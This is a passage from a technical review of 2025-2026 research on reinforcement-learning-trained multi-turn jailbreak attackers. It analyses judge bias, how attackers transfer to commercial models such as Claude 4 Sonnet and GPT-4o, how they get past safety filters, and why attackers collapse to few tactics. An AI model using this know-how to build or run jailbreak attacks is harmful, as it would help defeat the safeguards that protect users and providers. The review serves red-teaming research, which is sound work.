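The simplest safeguard is to test with a judge that had no part in training. Three of the five main attackers trained on whole conversations since October 2025 meet this standard in their main HarmBench results:

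| Attacker | Judge in training | Judge in the main test | Separate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DialTree | HarmAug-Guard | GPT-4o | Yes |
| TROJail | HarmBench classifier | HarmBench classifier | No |
| SEMA | GPT-4.1-mini | HarmBench classifier | Yes |
| TRACE | HarmBench classifier | HarmBench classifier | No |
| DC-GRPO | Qwen3Guard | HarmBench classifier | Yes |

In TROJail's equations, the same harm score serves as the reward and decides whether an attack has succeeded. Both groups that used one judge for both purposes also tested their attackers with other judges. TROJail kept its lead over MTSA under two other judges. He et al. report that TRACE stayed ahead of existing methods when GPT-4o and Llama Guard 4 were the judges.

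These checks are better evidence for the ranking of the methods than for their success rates. An attacker could still beat a weaker one under every judge even if half of its reported successes were false.

A separate judge gives little protection if it makes the same mistakes as the training judge. In the example with one harmless style, 27% of the replies after the first round are truly harmful, but the training judge flags 97% of them. A second judge that also catches 90% of harmful replies, but wrongly flags only 5% of the harmless style, would flag 28%. If it wrongly flagged half of the harmless style, it would flag 61%. Judges that have similar training data or are derived from the same model are likely to make some of the same mistakes. HarmAug-Guard, for example, was trained on the outputs of Llama Guard 3, so Llama Guard 3 would be a poor choice for testing DialTree.

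GPT-4o is a better choice of judge. Of these five groups, only Guo and colleagues use a stricter scale for their headline figure. An attack counts as a success only if GPT-4o gives the reply the highest of five scores, which is meant for replies that fulfil the request completely. DialTree's average success rate of 81.5% under this judge is good evidence that its attacker did more than exploit HarmAug-Guard. But GPT-4o was also one of the twelve targets, so it judged its own replies when it was the target.

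Guo and colleagues also compared GPT-4o with human raters on 132 exchanges from 30 conversations. They report agreement as Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed share of agreement and $p_e$ is the share expected by chance. They found a kappa of 0.747, which they describe as substantial. If chance agreement was 50%, GPT-4o and the humans agreed on about 87% of the exchanges and disagreed on about 17 of them. If chance agreement was 70%, they disagreed on about 10 exchanges.

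Agreement with human raters is stronger validation than agreement with another model, but the sample is small, and exchanges from the same conversation resemble one another. The raters were three of the paper's authors, using the same scoring rules as GPT-4o. Kappa also doesn't distinguish wrongly accepted replies, which raise the success rate, from wrongly rejected ones, which lower it.

If researchers knew the two error rates separately, they could correct a reported success rate. When the judge reports a share $q$ of replies as harmful, the true share is

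$$p = \frac{q - f}{c - f}$$

If the judge catches 90% of harmful replies and wrongly flags 5% of harmless ones, a reported attack success rate of 50% would mean a true rate of 53%. If it instead wrongly flags 30% of the harmless replies to the trained attacker, the true rate would be 33%. Correcting the reported rate therefore requires human labels for a sample of that attacker's conversations, including some that the judge rejected.

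### Why published success rates can't be ranked

X-Teaming, which uses untrained models, appears in several of these papers as a baseline. Against Llama-3.1-8B on HarmBench goals, its reported success rate is 77.0%, 43.0% or 38.4%, depending on the paper:

| | Xiong and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 77.0% | 43.0% | 38.4% |
| Attempts per goal | 3 | 1 | 1 |
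| Number of goals | 200 | 200 | 159 |
| Judge | HarmBench classifier | GPT-4o | HarmBench classifier |
| Standard for success | Score of 0.9 | 5 out of 5 | Score of 0.9 |

Belaire and colleagues report a fourth figure, 86.1%, for conversations of up to 30 turns.

The number of attempts probably explains most of the gap between the first figure and the other two. Three independent attempts at 38.4% each would give 76.6%, almost exactly the rate that Xiong and colleagues report, but real repeated attempts add less. Guo and colleagues measured X-Teaming's average success rate on four targets at 44.9% with one attempt, 69.6% with three and 78.9% with five, whereas three independent attempts would have given about 82%. The same 25-point gain from one attempt to three would raise 43.0% to about 68%, which leaves about nine points for other differences.

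The gap between 43.0% and 38.4% may be due to chance. If we treat the goals as random samples, the margins of error are about 7 and 8 points. Besides the judge and the number of goals, the two tests also differed in how the target generated its replies. DialTree's evaluation limited replies to 150 tokens, or roughly 110 words, while TRACE's allowed 1,024. A short limit can cut off a harmful answer before it becomes detailed enough to count. DialTree's evaluation also sampled the target's replies randomly, while TRACE's always used the most probable next token.

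If protocols only shifted all the rates up or down together, the ranking of the methods would still be comparable between papers. But the ranking changes too. The table shows success rates on HarmBench goals against Llama-3.1-8B, in percent:

| Method | Xiong and colleagues | Guo and colleagues | He and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| TROJail | 84.5 | – | 63.9 |
| X-Teaming | 77.0 | 43.0 | 38.4 |
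| AutoDAN-Turbo | 72.3 | 38.5 | 46.5 |
| MTSA | 63.5 | 41.0 | – |
| ActorAttack | 59.0 | 12.0 | 29.6 |
| Jailbreak-R1 | 50.8 | 17.0 | 34.0 |
| Siren | 37.0 | – | 60.8 |

The number of attempts explains TROJail's drop, since He and colleagues' rerun came close to the published rate with three attempts. It can't explain the difference in Siren's results, because Siren did much better with one attempt in one paper than with three in the other. Both groups used HarmBench's classifier with the same threshold, so the judge probably isn't the cause either. The two groups probably trained or ran Siren differently. Siren is 40 points behind X-Teaming in Xiong and colleagues' results but 22 points ahead in He and colleagues'.

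Even a single paper can measure attack success by different standards. He et al. used HarmBench's classifier and one attempt for their main results on open models, but used Llama Guard 4 and five attempts for commercial models. The extra attempts alone make the commercial models look easier to attack than they would with one attempt.

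## 2025 and 2026: success against models not seen in training

Training an attacker takes thousands of replies from its target, so researchers usually train against a small open model they can run themselves. Red teams often care more about other models, such as commercial ones. Transfer means success against a target not used in training, but the term also refers to two related claims that need separate evidence.

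Xiong and colleagues trained a TROJail attacker on AdvBench goals against Llama-3.1-8B. It then succeeded on 84.5% of new goals from HarmBench against the same model, and on 80.2% against Gemma-2-9B, which it had not been trained against. An attacker trained on Gemma itself reached 83.8%, so changing targets lowered the success rate by less than 4 points. Comparing 80.2% with 84.5% would not isolate this loss, because the two models also differ in how hard they are to attack.

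If the same fixed messages jailbreak two models, the models share a weakness. An attacker that holds a new conversation with the second model can also adjust to its replies, so its success may be due to that flexibility. SEMA's fixed scripts and SEMA-Auto's live conversations allow a rough comparison, since both attackers were trained against Llama-3.1-8B. On HarmBench, SEMA's success rate was 29.6 points lower against DeepSeek-V4-Flash than against Llama-3.1-8B, and SEMA-Auto's was 10.7 points lower. If a success at any turn counts, the drops are 24.6 and 13.3 points, so stopping at a better moment explains some, but not all, of SEMA-Auto's advantage on the new target.

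### From a 1-billion-parameter model to Claude 4 Sonnet

Guo and colleagues trained DialTree only against Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, a model small enough to run on a phone, and tested it on twelve other models. They also tested the attacker as it was after imitation training, before reinforcement learning (RL) began. The table shows success rates on HarmBench in percent, with one attempt per goal:

| Target | Before RL | After RL | Gain |
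|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.5 | 71.0 | 69.5 |
| Grok-4 | 7.5 | 75.0 | 67.5 |
| o3-mini | 22.0 | 86.5 | 64.5 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 3.0 | 53.5 | 50.5 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 43.0 | 88.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-4o | 44.5 | 86.0 | 41.5 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 48.5 | 87.5 | 39.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 53.5 | 90.0 | 36.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 50.5 | 83.0 | 32.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 51.0 | 81.5 | 30.5 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 60.5 | 89.5 | 29.0 |
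| Mistral-7B | 58.0 | 85.0 | 27.0 |

Reinforcement learning raised the average success rate by 44.5 percentage points, more than half of the final rate. None of these models was used in training, so the whole gain is transfer. The gain was largest on the models that had best resisted the earlier attacker. With five attempts per goal, reinforcement learning raised success against Claude 4 Sonnet from 4% to 96.5%, compared with 32.5% for X-Teaming.

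The average success rate across targets is more dependable than the rate for any one target. Over five repeated training runs, the mean success rate against Grok-4 was 90.4%, about 15 points above the rate in the table. A change in training can also lower success much more against one new target than against others. Increasing the number of training goals from 200 to 500 sharply lowered success against GPT-4o, but lowered it by only 3 points against Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B.

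### Does a resistant training target help?

Xiong and colleagues trained a separate TROJail attacker against each of four models and tested it on the other three. Attackers trained against Gemma and Llama, the two models that were harder to attack, averaged 84.55% and 82.22% success on the other models. Those trained against Qwen and Mistral averaged 72.93% and 55.86%. The researchers concluded that training against a more robust model forces an attacker to learn strategies that generalize better.

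Each average leaves out the model that the attacker trained on, so no two averages cover the same targets. An attacker trained on a hard model skips a hard test, and one trained on an easy model skips an easy test. To see how much this matters, suppose that the success rate of attacker $i$ on target $j$ is $a_i + e_j$, where $a_i$ is the attacker's skill and $e_j$ is how easy the target is. Let $\bar S_i$ be the average of the attacker trained on model $i$ over the other $n-1$ models. The difference between two attackers' averages is then

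$$\bar S_i-\bar S_k=(a_i-a_k)+\frac{e_k-e_i}{n-1}$$

With four models, if one of two equally skilled attackers was trained on a model that is 20 points harder, that attacker scores 20/3, or about 6.7, points higher.

The full results on HarmBench, with three attempts per goal, are uneven. The diagonal gives the success rate on the training target.

| Trained against | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B | Gemma-2-9B | Mistral-7B |
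|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 84.5 | 85.5 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 67.3 | 92.0 | 75.5 | 93.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 71.3 | 92.0 | 83.8 | 95.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 45.3 | 86.3 | 48.0 | 93.8 |

The attackers trained on Gemma, Llama and Mistral had success rates of 92.0%, 85.5% and 86.3% against Qwen. The Mistral-trained attacker did slightly better than the Llama-trained one, even though Mistral was the easiest model to attack. But against Llama and Gemma, the Mistral-trained attacker was 26 and 32 points behind the best attacker trained on another model, while the Qwen-trained attacker was only 4 and 5 points behind.

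A fairer method is to take two attackers at a time and compare them on the two models that are new to both. These are the averages over all three sets of goals:

| Attackers compared | Models new to both | Success rates (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-trained and Llama-trained | Qwen, Mistral | 93.7 and 87.7 |
| Gemma-trained and Qwen-trained | Llama, Mistral | 80.8 and 75.6 |
| Gemma-trained and Mistral-trained | Llama, Qwen | 79.2 and 63.7 |
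| Llama-trained and Qwen-trained | Gemma, Mistral | 79.6 and 80.2 |
| Llama-trained and Mistral-trained | Qwen, Gemma | 79.3 and 62.7 |
| Qwen-trained and Mistral-trained | Llama, Gemma | 63.0 and 41.2 |

The Llama-trained attacker's lead of 9.3 points over the Qwen-trained one disappears. The Gemma-trained attacker still comes first in all its comparisons, but its leads of 5 or 6 points over the Llama-trained and Qwen-trained attackers are small enough to be due to variation between training runs. The Mistral-trained attacker comes last by 15 to 22 points each time. These results still support the narrower claim that training against a very permissive model can leave an attacker badly prepared for resistant ones, though the evidence comes mostly from Mistral. Qwen was almost as easy to attack (92.3% on average, compared with 94.3% for Mistral), yet training on it produced a much better attacker,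 so resistance can't be the only factor.

One possible reason is that GRPO learns little from groups in which every conversation succeeds, which are common against a permissive target. Training also doesn't push the attacker to become more careful if blunt requests already work. Groups in which every conversation fails are just as uninformative, so the most useful training target may be one that the attacker beats some of the time.

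### One training target or two

He and colleagues trained TRACE attackers against single models and then one attacker against both gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B. The table shows success rates with one attempt, averaged over three sets of goals, in percent:

| Trained against | Qwen2.5-7B | gpt-oss-20b | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.9 | 42.9 | 41.3 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 86.5 | 80.1 | 57.4 |
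| Llama-3.1-8B | 87.0 | 51.2 | 78.4 |
| gpt-oss-20b and Llama-3.1-8B | 89.6 | 84.3 | 87.4 |

They report that the two-target attacker averaged 89.6% on unseen targets, compared with 72.0% and 69.1% for the attackers trained on gpt-oss-20b or Llama alone. This comparison has the same flaw as TROJail's. The two-target attacker's only unseen target was Qwen, the easiest of the three models, while each single-target attacker was also tested on a harder one. Against Qwen, the second training target added only about 3 points.

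The table also seems to support training on resistant models. Against Llama, the gpt-oss-trained attacker beat the Qwen-trained one by 16 points, and against gpt-oss-20b, the Llama-trained attacker beat the Qwen-trained one by 8. The published averages differ in the same direction, but by much more (27 to 30 points).

However, TRACE's penalty for refusals can affect transfer more than the choice of training target does. A Qwen-trained attacker succeeded against gpt-oss-20b 66.2% of the time without the penalty and 41.4% with it. Adding the penalty to an attacker trained on Gemma-3-27B lowered its success against Gemini 2.5 Pro from 70.2% to 31.2%, but raised its success against Gemma from 76.5% to 83.9%. He and colleagues infer that the penalty fits the attacker more closely to the training target's own limits. The single-target attackers in the table appear to have been trained with the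 penalty and the two-target attacker without it, so the Qwen-trained attacker's poor transfer may come as much from the penalty as from an easy training target.

Two attackers without the penalty can be compared on commercial models. The Gemma-trained attacker succeeded on 68.8% of HarmBench goals against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 70.2% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, while the two-target attacker reached 79.7% and 77.8%. This is better evidence for training on several models, though a different pair of training targets might have produced a different gap.

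This result also counts against the idea that attackers transfer best within a family of models. Google makes both Gemma and Gemini, yet the attacker trained on models from OpenAI and Meta did better. He and colleagues support the idea with their Qwen-trained attacker, which succeeded on 64.2% of goals against the much larger Qwen2.5-72B but only 43.2% against gpt-oss-20b. But Qwen2.5-72B may simply be easier to attack than gpt-oss-20b. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test attackers from several families on the same target.

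### From easy targets to hard ones

Transfer to a harder model is a more demanding test than transfer to an easier one. With three attempts and a success at any turn, the dynamic version of DC-GRPO averaged 98.4% on the three unseen models in its main test, after training on Llama-3.1-8B. Park and colleagues also ran a stricter test that allowed one conversation and counted only the last reply, and they included SEMA. These are averages over three sets of goals, in percent:

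| Target | DC-GRPO, dynamic | SEMA |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B (used in training) | 71.4 | 71.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 86.6 | 73.4 |
| Mistral-7B | 83.0 | 60.0 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 57.2 | 42.2 |
| gpt-oss-20B | 2.1 | 0.1 |

The two attackers did equally well against the training target, but DC-GRPO's was 13.3 points ahead against models not seen in training. Success against the training target is therefore a poor guide to success against other models. DC-GRPO's attacker may have done better because it reads the target's replies, but it also started from a newer and larger model.

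Both attackers almost always failed against gpt-oss-20B. When Park and colleagues trained DC-GRPO against gpt-oss-20B instead, it succeeded on 88% to 96% of goals against that model, depending on the version and learning-rate schedule, and on 96% to 99% against the four easier models. These figures again count a success at any turn in any of three attempts. Training against gpt-oss-20B therefore greatly improved results against that model, but the Llama-trained attacker had already done about as well against the easier ones.

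Attackers trained on an easier model can still succeed against gpt-oss-20b. DialTree's attacker reached 53.5% after training on the 1-billion-parameter Llama, and TRACE's Llama-trained attacker reached 51.2%. SEMA's paper reports 39% on HarmBench with five turns, but SEMA scored zero on these goals when Park and colleagues reran it. Differences in the attacker, the measure and the target's settings could all contribute to these varying results. He and colleagues, for example, ran gpt-oss-20b at its low reasoning setting. A single failed transfer is therefore weak evidence that the target is safe from that method.

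### Why attackers transfer

Lenient judges may raise some published transfer rates by counting vague or irrelevant answers as successes, but they can't account for transfer as a whole. Slingshot is the clearest evidence, because a program confirms each success. Nellessen and Kachman trained it against one model and report a success rate of 56.0% against Gemini 2.5 Flash and 39.2% against Meta-SecAlign-8B, a model fine-tuned to resist manipulation by outside instructions. Other judges also confirm transfer in conversations. TRACE's two-target attacker averaged 89.6% against Qwen under HarmBench's classifier and 87.0% when success required the highest harm score from GPT-4o.

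Similarity between training and test goals is harder to rule out. Xiong and colleagues removed 25 of StrongREJECT's 313 goals because they also occurred in AdvBench, and 45 of JailbreakBench's 100 because they occurred in AdvBench or HarmBench. With this much overlap, many of the remaining goals probably differ from training goals only in wording. SEMA's success rate was only about five points lower on HarmBench than on AdvBench, most of whose goals it had been trained on. The small difference could mean that SEMA had learned general methods or that the two sets are very similar. Leaving a whole category of harm out of training would be a better test.

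Similar goals may make success against a new target easier if an attacker has learned approaches to a subject that work on many models. They can't explain that success by themselves, because the target still has to comply.

The results for scripts suggest that many models share weaknesses. SEMA succeeded on 80.5% of HarmBench goals against GPT-4.1-mini, more than the 73.0% it reached against its training target, without seeing a reply from either. Some of DialTree's success also required no adaptation. Guo and colleagues found that 26.1% of its conversations drew a reply with the highest harm score on the first turn. Models from different companies are trained on much of the same public text and undergo similar safety training, which may be why they fail in similar ways. But the large gaps in TRACE's results show that some weaknesses are specific to one model.

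General conversational skill probably also helps attacks transfer. In DialTree's conversations, the share of replies with the highest harm score rose from 26.1% on the first turn to 60% on the fourth, and SEMA-Auto's performance fell less than SEMA's when they moved to DeepSeek-V4-Flash. But a rising success rate doesn't prove that the attacker adapts, because a good script would also build context over several turns. Researchers could replay DialTree's successful conversations word for word against other models and compare the results with live conversations. If the replays worked nearly as well, shared weaknesses would explain most of the transfer. On present evidence, shared weaknesses seem to explain a large part of it, and adaptation seems to matter more when the new target differs a lot from the old one.

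### Newer models and separate filters

Most of these targets are now old. The four models in TROJail's experiments and GPT-4o came out in 2024, and Claude 4 Sonnet, Grok-4, o3-mini, GPT-4.1-mini, gpt-oss-20B and the Gemini 2.5 models came out in 2025. By late 2026, the makers of the commercial models had all released newer ones. DialTree's 71% against Claude 4 Sonnet is good evidence that an attacker trained against a small model could break a strong model of its time, but not that the same attacker would break a current Claude model.

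In the SEMA-Auto experiments from October 2026, the Llama-trained attacker still succeeded on two thirds of HarmBench goals against DeepSeek-V4-Flash, a 2026 model. The experiments also included GPT-6 Astra, but those attackers were retrained against it, so the results don't measure transfer. Even after retraining, TRACE almost always failed against Astra, and SEMA failed on most goals. It would be risky to assume that an attacker trained on a 2024 model would do better, but it is possible, because training directly against Astra may have produced too few successes to learn from.

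A deployed chatbot may also have a separate filter that checks messages and replies. Guo and colleagues simulated this by pairing three targets with safety classifiers. An attack counted only if the classifier passed both the attacker's message and the target's reply, and GPT-4o still gave the reply the highest harm score. The success rates are in percent:

| Target and filter | Before RL, no filter | Before RL, filter | After RL, no filter | After RL, filter |
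|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B with Llama Guard 3 | 51.0 | 20.0 | 81.5 | 76.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B with ShieldGemma | 50.5 | 37.5 | 83.0 | 61.5 |
| GPT-4.1-mini with gpt-oss-safeguard | 53.5 | 45.0 | 90.0 | 85.5 |

Llama Guard 3 cut the attacker's success rate by 61% before reinforcement learning, but by only 6% afterwards. ShieldGemma cut it by 26% in both cases. Yet Llama Guard 3 had flagged 74.5% of plain HarmBench requests as harmful, and ShieldGemma only 41.4%. A filter's detection rate on direct requests can therefore poorly predict how well it stops a trained attacker.

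The result for Llama Guard 3 is surprising because DialTree's training judge was trained on that classifier's outputs. The attacker earned rewards for exchanges that the judge flagged as harmful, so we would expect Llama Guard 3 to flag many of them too. One possible reason is that the training judge also received the attacker's goal, which a filter in a real product wouldn't have. Seeing the goal may make a harmless-looking exchange look harmful.

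These pairings are simpler than many commercial systems. A provider can combine several filters, examine the conversation as a whole and keep its rules secret. Guo and colleagues also point out that providers may block customers who repeatedly trigger safety violations. An attacker that needs three tries to get past a filter might be blocked before the third.

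## 2025 to November 2026: why trained attackers repeat themselves

A high success rate, even against new models, doesn't show how many different weaknesses an attacker has found. An attacker that achieved every HarmBench goal with one tactic would score 100%, but fixing the weakness behind that tactic could leave many others in place. Reinforcement learning tends to produce such attackers, a narrowing that researchers call collapse. In the examples described earlier, Perez and colleagues' attacker kept asking one type of question, Slingshot converged on short instructions, and SEMA-Auto's attacker made the same stopping decision whatever the target wrote.

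Most direct measurements of collapse come from studies of single-turn attackers. Multi-turn attackers use similar algorithms and rewards, so they probably face the same pressure. But a conversation offers more ways to vary an attack, so the extent of collapse may differ.

### A small lead is enough

Suppose the attacker chooses among a fixed set of tactics, and tactic $a$ earns an average reward of $r(a)$. Let $b$ be the weight of the Kullback–Leibler penalty for moving away from the reference model. The policy that maximizes the reward minus the penalty is

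$$\pi^*(a)=\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a)\,e^{r(a)/b}}{\sum_{a'}\pi_{\text{ref}}(a')\,e^{r(a')/b}}$$

This policy multiplies each tactic's original probability by $e^{r(a)/b}$ and rescales the results so that they sum to 1. If one tactic earns 0.1 more than another, the odds between them shift by a factor of $e^{0.1/b}$. The table shows the effect on two tactics that start out equally likely:

| Penalty weight $b$ | Shift in the odds | Final share of the better tactic |
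|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.7-fold | 73% |
| 0.05 | 7.4-fold | 88% |
| 0.01 | about 22,000-fold | 99.995% |

With a weak penalty, a tactic that succeeds 80% of the time almost disappears if another succeeds 90% of the time. This is the expected result of a reward that counts successes and gives no credit for finding a second weakness. Training usually stops before it reaches the best policy, so real attackers should be more varied than the formula predicts.

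GRPO's standardization can strengthen the effect. If half of all attempts succeed, the standard deviation of the rewards is 0.5, and dividing by it turns a gap of 0.1 into 0.2. If the standard deviation stays near 0.5, the odds shift about 7.4-fold at $b = 0.1$ instead of 2.7-fold.

When two tactics earn the same reward, the formula leaves their odds unchanged, but luck can still eliminate one of them. Suppose eight attempts succeed in each round, and the attacker then uses each tactic in proportion to its successes. If by chance five successes come from tactic A and three from tactic B, A's share rises from 50% to 62.5%, and A will probably supply more of the next eight successes. Neither tactic gains on average, but the chance that two attempts use different tactics shrinks by an eighth each round, from 50% at the start to 13% after ten rounds and 3% after twenty.

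Once the attacker has stopped trying a tactic, no reward can bring it back, as with SEMA-Auto's stopping decision. GRPO slows this drift because it changes probabilities more gradually than in this example. The penalty also pulls the odds back towards their starting values.

### How narrow attackers become

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) introduced Self-RedTeam, a single-turn method in which one model learns to play both attacker and defender. For comparison, the researchers trained an attacker alone against a fixed defender. They then used GPT-4o to sort the attacks into 35 tactics.

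The attacker trained alone used one tactic in 86.3% of its attacks, while no tactic accounted for more than 30% of the self-play attacker's. The effective number of tactics, which is roughly how many equally common tactics would give the same variety, was 1.9 for the attacker trained alone and 4.6 for the self-play attacker.

Both attackers had to rewrite a given request without changing its intent. The attacker trained alone managed this only about 60% of the time by the end, and it kept returning to a few subjects even when the requests were about something else. So part of its collapse was a narrowing of subjects rather than tactics. A reward based on relevance to the goal, like SEMA's, should discourage this narrowing, but it wouldn't stop an attacker from using one tactic for every goal.

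*TriPlay-RL* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), another single-turn study, reports a more extreme case. It measured variety as 1 minus the attacks' average similarity in wording and meaning, so identical attacks score 0. An attacker trained alone, without any reward for variety, scored 0.004. This collapsed attacker succeeded 98.2% of the time against one weak model but only 0.2% of the time against Llama-3.1-8B. (The paper's text gives the second figure as 2.8%, but its table gives 0.2%.)

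In November 2026, Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, followed the loss through three training runs. The attacker wrote single messages and earned a reward only for success, and the defender learned too. After each update, the attacker wrote eight messages for each of 26 test goals. An encoder model turned the messages into vectors, and Tava averaged the cosine distance between all pairs of messages for the same goal. If $d_k(u)$ is this average for goal $k$ after $u$ updates, the attack diversity retention is

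$$\text{ADR}(u)=\frac{\sum_k d_k(u)}{\sum_k d_k(0)}$$

A value of 1 means that the attacker's messages are as spread out as before training, and 0.75 means that it has lost a quarter of the spread. The table shows the results after 24 attacker updates:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diversity retained | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| Diversity retained, comparing messages of similar length | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
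| Success on the first attempt, before and after training | 4% and 85% | 0% and 58% | 0% and 77% |
| Most common family of tactics, share of successes | 79% | 63% | 32% |

In two runs the spread first grew, to 1.41 and 1.66 times its starting value, and fell below 0.75 only after ten to twelve updates. Someone who stopped training early could therefore have concluded that reinforcement learning makes attackers more varied.

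Part of the measured loss of spread comes from message length. Messages grew longer in training, and longer messages for the same goal tend to have more similar vectors even before training. When Tava compared messages of similar length, the loss was about 30% instead of nearly 40%. He also decided when to stop after seeing intermediate results, which makes the reported confidence intervals too optimistic. But all three runs ended with a similar loss, and at the last checkpoint the spread had fallen on at least 22 of the 25 goals where a comparison was possible.

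### Different words, same tactic

Runs 1 and 3 retained the same amount of diversity, measured by the distance between messages, but 79% of run 1's successes came from one family of tactics, while most of run 3's were spread across four. Distance between messages is therefore a poor measure of how many tactics an attacker uses. The families are broad and an encoder labelled them automatically, but labelling errors are unlikely to explain such a large gap.

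*CoFiBreak* (Song, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explains part of the problem. Its experiments compared attack messages that shared a goal, a tactic or both. With one encoder and one list of tactics, the average similarity was 0.717 when both were the same. Changing only the tactic lowered it to 0.649, while changing only the goal lowered it to 0.347. The encoder's vectors mostly reflect what the attacker asks for, so even a completely different tactic moves the messages only slightly apart. Other encoders and tactic lists gave the same pattern.

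Measures of wording can also miss collapse. The most common, Self-BLEU, measures how many word sequences each text shares with the others, so a higher value means more repetition. In a second study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), Tava used a similar measure based on three-word sequences, but with higher values meaning less repetition. It stayed within 4% of its starting value throughout training, yet by the end of one run, 83% to 88% of the attacks began with the same four words, up from at most 16% about a quarter of the way through. Messages of several dozen words share few three-word sequences even when they follow one template, so the measure was close to its maximum from the beginning.

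Counting tactics addresses the question more directly, but the count depends on the list of tactics used. With a short list, different tactics can fall into the same category, and with a long one, small variations can count as separate tactics. A larger sample of successful attacks also usually contains more tactics, so Song and colleagues compared attackers at equal numbers of successes, as ecologists do when they compare the number of species in samples of different sizes.

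### Where the loss begins

In a second study, Tava looked for the step in training at which the attacker loses diversity. In each iteration, GRPO updated the attacker on a random subset of its messages. Tava compared three new runs: one in which the defender also learned, one with a frozen defender, and one in which the defender learned but the attacker's learning rate was halved. Diversity fell in all three, so it can fall even when the defender doesn't change.

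He thinks the loss of variety starts between the judge's score and the attacker's next messages. From the first iteration on, successful attacks on a goal were more alike than the full set of attacks on that goal. The average distance between successful attacks was 70% to 93% of the average across the full set. This held at all 72 updates in the three runs from the first study. GRPO makes messages like the successful ones more likely, so the next set of attacks should be less varied.

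Successful patterns also tended to keep succeeding. A new attack was 10 to 15 percentage points more likely to succeed if the most similar attack in the previous iteration had succeeded. Attacks with the most common opening succeeded 5 to 16 points more often than other attacks. Late in the run with the frozen defender, for example, they succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 47% for other attacks. Under the formula for the best policy, this 13-point difference (0.13) multiplies the odds of using that opening by 3.7 at $b = 0.1$ and by more than 400,000 at $b = 0.01$.

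Tava could largely rule out two other explanations. The random subset was as varied as the full set, so choosing it didn't cause the loss. Very large updates weren't necessary for the loss, since the run with the lower learning rate had none through most of training and still lost almost 30% of its spread. Longer messages explained part, but not all, of the loss in every run.

This account fits the theory but is unproven. Tava didn't measure whether updates made particular successful messages more probable, and he didn't change the reward to see whether the loss stopped. In the three earlier runs, tactics that were overrepresented among the successes hardly became more common in the next iteration (rank correlations of 0.15, 0.09 and −0.01). The correlations were higher in the new runs, between 0.30 and 0.65. A tactic may also succeed more often because the attacker has practised it more,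 in which case its higher success rate is partly a result of collapse. And with only one judge, some of the higher success rate could come from a style of reply that the judge tends to accept.

### More randomness and more branches

An obvious remedy is to reward the attacker for being less predictable. Entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over the possible next tokens, and it usually falls during training. Bullwinkel, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Attack and Defend*, tried two ways to keep it up. One added a bonus whenever entropy fell too low. The other, called OPEFO, rescaled the updates so that changes raising entropy balanced those lowering it. They trained three otherwise identical single-turn attackers against GPT-4.1:

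| | No remedy | Entropy bonus | OPEFO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final entropy per token | 1.02 | 1.60 | 1.17 |
| Self-BLEU (lower is more varied) | 0.42 | 0.30 | 0.38 |
| Average distance in meaning | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.30 |
| Attack success rate | 83.9% | 73.4% | 83.8% |

The bonus made the attacks somewhat more varied but lowered their success rate by about ten points. At a slightly higher weight, it made the attacker's output incoherent. OPEFO had almost no effect. In the samples the researchers read, attackers trained with OPEFO or with no remedy almost always used the same kind of fictional framing. Attackers trained with the bonus used more settings and professions but still placed the request in a harmless-looking scenario.

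An entropy bonus is a weak way to diversify an attacker's tactics, because the attacker can earn most of the bonus by varying its words. As a rough calculation, if a message has 20 places where the attacker can choose between two synonyms, one tactic has over a million possible wordings. Choosing among them at random adds 20 bits of entropy, while choosing at random among eight tactics adds only three.

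TROJail's objective also contains an entropy term. Song and colleagues measured variety after removing the influence of the goal. TROJail was the most varied of nine older attackers, scoring 0.340 on AdvBench and 0.366 on HarmBench, while SEMA scored 0.174 and 0.197. The entropy term may have helped, but TROJail, unlike SEMA, also reads the target's replies, and different replies lead to different follow-up messages.

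DialTree's branching makes the attacker try several messages at the same point in a conversation. Guo and colleagues report a Self-BLEU of 0.554 with one branch per turn, 0.221 with two, 0.160 with four and 0.269 with eight. The attacker repeated itself much less with branching, although more with eight branches than with four. That increase may be due to variation between training runs or, as with DialTree's seven-turn conversations, to the cap on open conversations. Self-BLEU measures only wording, so these figures don't show how many tactics the attacker used.

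### Rewarding variety directly

Curiosity-driven red teaming had already rewarded single prompts for being new. Tan and colleagues similarly penalized successful attacks that resembled earlier successful ones. In an attacker trained alone, this raised the variety score from 0.004 to 0.156, which is still low. In *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model* (April 2026), a diversity loss sometimes wrecked training.

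CoFiBreak, from October 2026, applies the idea to conversations. As in SEMA, the attacker writes all its messages in advance, and CoFiBreak keeps SEMA's reward for success. Song and colleagues add a coarse reward for using different tactics and a fine reward for using the same tactic in different ways. Only scripts that do well enough on the success reward can earn either diversity reward. Otherwise, the attacker could earn them with unusual messages that don't work.

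For the coarse reward, a language model labels the tactics in every message. Let $p_{i,k}$ be the share of tactic $k$ in script $i$, and let $\bar p_k$ be its average share among the eligible scripts for the same goal. The reward is

$$R_i=-\sum_k p_{i,k}\log \bar p_k+\alpha\sum_k p_{i,k}\log p_{i,k}$$

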